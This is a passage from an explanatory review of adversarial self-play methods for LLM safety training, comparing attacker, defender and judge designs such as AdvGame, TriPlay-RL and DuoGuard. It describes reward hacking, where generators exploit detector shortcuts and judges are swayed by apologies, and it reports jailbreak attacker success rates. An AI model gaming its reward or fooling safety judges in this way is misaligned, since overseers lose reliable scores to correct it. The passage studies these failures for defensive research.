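The pointwise run had better reward curves for both the attacker and the defender, so choosing a model by those curves alone would have meant keeping the worse one. Paulus and colleagues attribute the mismatch to reward hacking, and add that the curves weren't comparable because they came from different judges. The second point weakens the first, because a more lenient judge would also give higher scores, and noisy scores could have produced a worse defender without any hacking. The same ambiguity affects their finding that a 7-billion-parameter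 judge gave higher rewards than a 32-billion-parameter one. Whatever the reason, the drop in both safety and usefulness is solid evidence that the pointwise signal was worse.

With GRPO in place of DPO, pairwise judging made the defender safer but noticeably less useful. Pairwise judging can also be manipulated. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 result by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

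A pairwise judge only superficially resembles R3GAN's paired discriminator. The discriminator compares samples from two sources, so it gives no useful signal once the sources match. AdvGame's defender judge compares two responses from the same defender, and a single comparison still shows which response is better.

Pairwise judging doesn't measure the defender's progress over training. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, even if both responses are harmful, so the defender's average win rate against itself stays at 50% throughout training. AdvGame therefore needs separate scores to draw its training curves, although it doesn't train on those scores.

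### An evaluator as third player

A fixed judge may fail on text it wasn't trained on, and one remedy is to keep training it on the players' latest text. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this by training three models in turn: an attacker, a defender and an evaluator. The evaluator classifies each of the defender's responses, and the defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful response.

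The evaluator is trained to reproduce the labels that a panel of other models gives to prompts and responses from the current game. Several safety models vote on whether a response is safe, and other models then judge whether it is useful. The evaluator's training objective doesn't depend on which player wins, so it isn't an opponent in the way a discriminator is.

The panel also keeps the evaluator from drifting. Tan and colleagues argue that fixed evaluators can't support safety training for long because harm depends on context. But they don't describe the panel as learning from the game, so the standard stays fixed and the evaluator only practises applying it to a wider range of text. That should reduce errors on unfamiliar text, but it can't correct errors that the panel's members share. If three models each err independently 10% of the time, a majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time,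 but if all three misread the same disguised request, voting doesn't correct the error.

Changing the evaluator also means scores from different rounds can't be compared, so Tan and colleagues measured the attackers with an outside judge, GPT-5.2. The 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against an untrained Qwen3-8B model rose from 22% to 68% over 16 rounds. An attacker that had only learned to fool its own evaluator would probably not have done so well with GPT-5.2 as judge. The share of JailbreakBench attacks that succeeded against the defender of the same size fell from 31.5% to 4.6% after ten rounds.

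The evaluator's accuracy rose steadily on a test set of 3,000 responses. That test is easier than the game because the researchers kept only responses on which two automatic labelling methods agreed. This removed many of the borderline cases, where a judge is most likely to fail.

### A classifier as the defender

DuoGuard needs no separate judge during the game, because its defender is a classifier. *MrGuard* (2025) describes DuoGuard as reinforcement learning that repeatedly updates two models together, a generator of multilingual training data and a guardrail, which is a model that screens text for harm. This structure is closer to a GAN than AdvGame's is, since one player writes samples and the other classifies them. But the guardrail classifies text as "harmful" or "harmless" instead of "real" or "generated", so a perfect guardrail doesn't end up guessing, as a GAN's discriminator does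 when the generator is perfect.

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) presents DuoGuard, a guardrail whose average F1 score (a measure that combines precision with the share of harmful text caught) was more than 10% above that of LlamaGuard3, a much larger model. DuoGuard took 16 milliseconds per input, compared with 59 for LlamaGuard3. Three different base models trained on the game's data all scored between 71 and 76 in each of four languages, so the data were useful for training more than just the classifier that helped to produce them.

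Such a game depends on accurate labels for the generated text. If a generator rewrites a harmful example until it is harmless but the example keeps its old label, a classifier that correctly calls it harmless is marked wrong. The generator is then rewarded for producing bad data, and the classifier trains on it. To keep the classifier from drifting, the game needs labels whose accuracy doesn't depend on either player. Any drift can be detected only with outside benchmarks, such as the six used for DuoGuard.

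### Shortcuts against a detector

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) observed this failure directly in *Hallucination Self-Play*. A hallucination here is a statement that a source document contradicts or doesn't support. A generator reads a question and some passages and writes a false but plausible answer, and a detector tries to recognise it. Both start from the same small language model, and the detector first learns from human-labelled examples.

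The detector checks each answer ten times. If it flags the answer in a share $p$ of the checks, the generator earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \\ 1-p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so the best answers are difficult to detect but not impossible. Every answer from the generator carries the label "hallucinated" when the detector trains on it. The faithful examples come from the original model, and the program keeps only those consistent with the known correct answer.

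The generator found two shortcuts. It could write a faithful answer, which the detector seldom flags because there is nothing to flag. It could also write something empty or evasive. The remedy for the first was a gate: an answer earns a reward only if the known correct answer is missing from it, or if it names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages. Evasive answers pass this gate, since they too omit the correct answer, so Yang and colleagues added a penalty of −1 for them. They then removed each safeguard in turn:

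| Version | Average reward | Answers kept for training, out of 500 | Real hallucinations among 10 checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 0.288 | 91 | 9 |
| No penalty for evasion | 0.333 | 277 | 7 |
| No gate | 1.000 | 500 | 0 |

As in AdvGame, the worst run had the highest reward. Without the gate, the generator had a perfect score but produced no hallucinations in the sample. The formula can't give more than 0.9 with ten checks, so that run must have used a slightly different reward. Ten examples are too few to estimate exact rates, but the difference between nine and none is clear.

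With both safeguards, self-play improved the detector. Its average on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 hallucination tests, rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. When the generator stayed frozen, the average rose to 83.3 after one round but fell to 73.6 after a second. AdvGame's defender also got most of its benefit from an attacker that didn't improve, and the later drop with the frozen generator suggests that such a benefit can run out.

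The question-answering dataset limits how far the detector drifts, because its correct answers don't depend on either player. The detector still drifts somewhat. On another benchmark, RAGTruth, a version of the detector that reasons before deciding caught 72% of hallucinations after three rounds of self-play, up from 63% before, while its precision fell from 80% to 77%. For most requests, there is no comparable known answer about whether they are harmful. Prompt injection comes closest, because a program can check whether a secret leaked.

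### Judges and defenders trained together

Researchers could also train a judge together with the model it scores. Paulus and colleagues mention *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a safety judge and a defender in a collaborative game. Tan and colleagues describe Cooper as a response to reward hacking. Cooper trains a reward model alongside the model it rewards and uses a rule-based verifier to keep correcting the reward model.

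Cooper's verifier shows that a judge trained jointly with the players needs outside labels. Without them, if the judge is rewarded when the defender scores well, both do best when the judge calls every response safe. If it is instead rewarded when the defender scores badly, it becomes a discriminator and learns to mark down whatever the defender writes, including good answers. Rules can supply the labels in mathematics, but for harm they have to come from people or from a model outside the game.

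### Realism is a different question from harm

A discriminator trained to tell people's attacks from the attacker's can't replace the judge, because it rewards the attacker for writing prompts that resemble people's, not for writing prompts that work. If people write prompt $x$ with probability $p_h(x)$ and the attacker writes it with probability $a(x)$, the optimal discriminator gives it a score of $p_h(x)/(p_h(x)+a(x))$, which doesn't depend on whether the prompt works.

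Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 80% of the time and makes up 2% of human attacks but 20% of the attacker's attacks. Another kind succeeds 5% of the time and makes up 20% of human attacks but 2% of the attacker's. The discriminator scores the first kind at 0.09 and the second at 0.91, so it pushes the attacker toward the kind that usually fails.

A discriminator is unsuitable as a harmfulness judge because one of its two classes consists of whatever a player currently writes. The same network, with the same loss, would be a harmfulness judge if it were trained on responses that people had labeled harmful or harmless.

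Su and colleagues ran into this distinction with video. A scorer that only separates real videos from generated ones can rely on faint traces of the generator that no viewer would notice. They therefore added a third group, real videos that people had labelled as poor. If $s$ is the score, $v^+$ a good real video, $v^-$ a poor real one and $\hat v$ a generated one, the scorer minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{s(\hat v)-s(v^+)}\right)\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{s(v^-)-s(v^+)}\right)\right]$$

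The first term is the paired discriminator loss, which stops being informative when the generator matches the good videos. The second is an ordinary preference loss on fixed, labelled examples, which continues to train the scorer to recognize quality. The full method raised the average of six video measures from 81.4 to 84.1. Most of the gain came from livelier motion, and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4.

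### A fixed judge with a learned discriminator

For an attacker, the two scores can stay separate. Let $J(x)$ be the average harm score that a fixed judge gives to responses to prompt $x$, and add a realism reward of weight $\lambda$ based on the discriminator's log ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim a}\left[J(x) + \lambda\log\frac{p_h(x)}{a(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim a}[J(x)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,p_h)$$

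This is the objective of the KL-penalized attacker, with human prompts in place of the starting model. Its solution has the same form, $a^*(x)\propto p_h(x)\,e^{J(x)/\lambda}$. The hybrid therefore pulls the attacker toward prompts that people write rather than prompts that its starting model is likely to produce, and developers need only a sample of human prompts, not their probabilities. The trade-off in choosing $\lambda$ remains. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the ratio of how often the attacker uses an attack to how often people write it is about 148 times as high for an attack that always works as for one that never does, and a smaller $\lambda$ brings back collapse.

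The equilibrium also differs from a GAN's. At the solution, the discriminator's log ratio equals a constant minus $J(x)/\lambda$, so it can still tell the attacker's prompts from human ones, and the most effective prompts look the least human. Its accuracy stays above 50%, so a developer can't use 50% accuracy as the signal to stop training.

A discriminator could compare the defender's responses with good answers to similar requests. It would give a low score to gibberish, or to a Chinese answer to an English question, without anyone writing a rule for it. It would help much less with the harmfulness judge's errors on ordinary text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence, and the discriminator would be unlikely to give fluent propaganda a low score because it reads like realistic text.

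Correcting those errors requires new human labels, which developers could add between training runs while keeping the judge fixed within each run. If they also store the old responses, they can rescore them with the new judge so that scores from different runs remain comparable.
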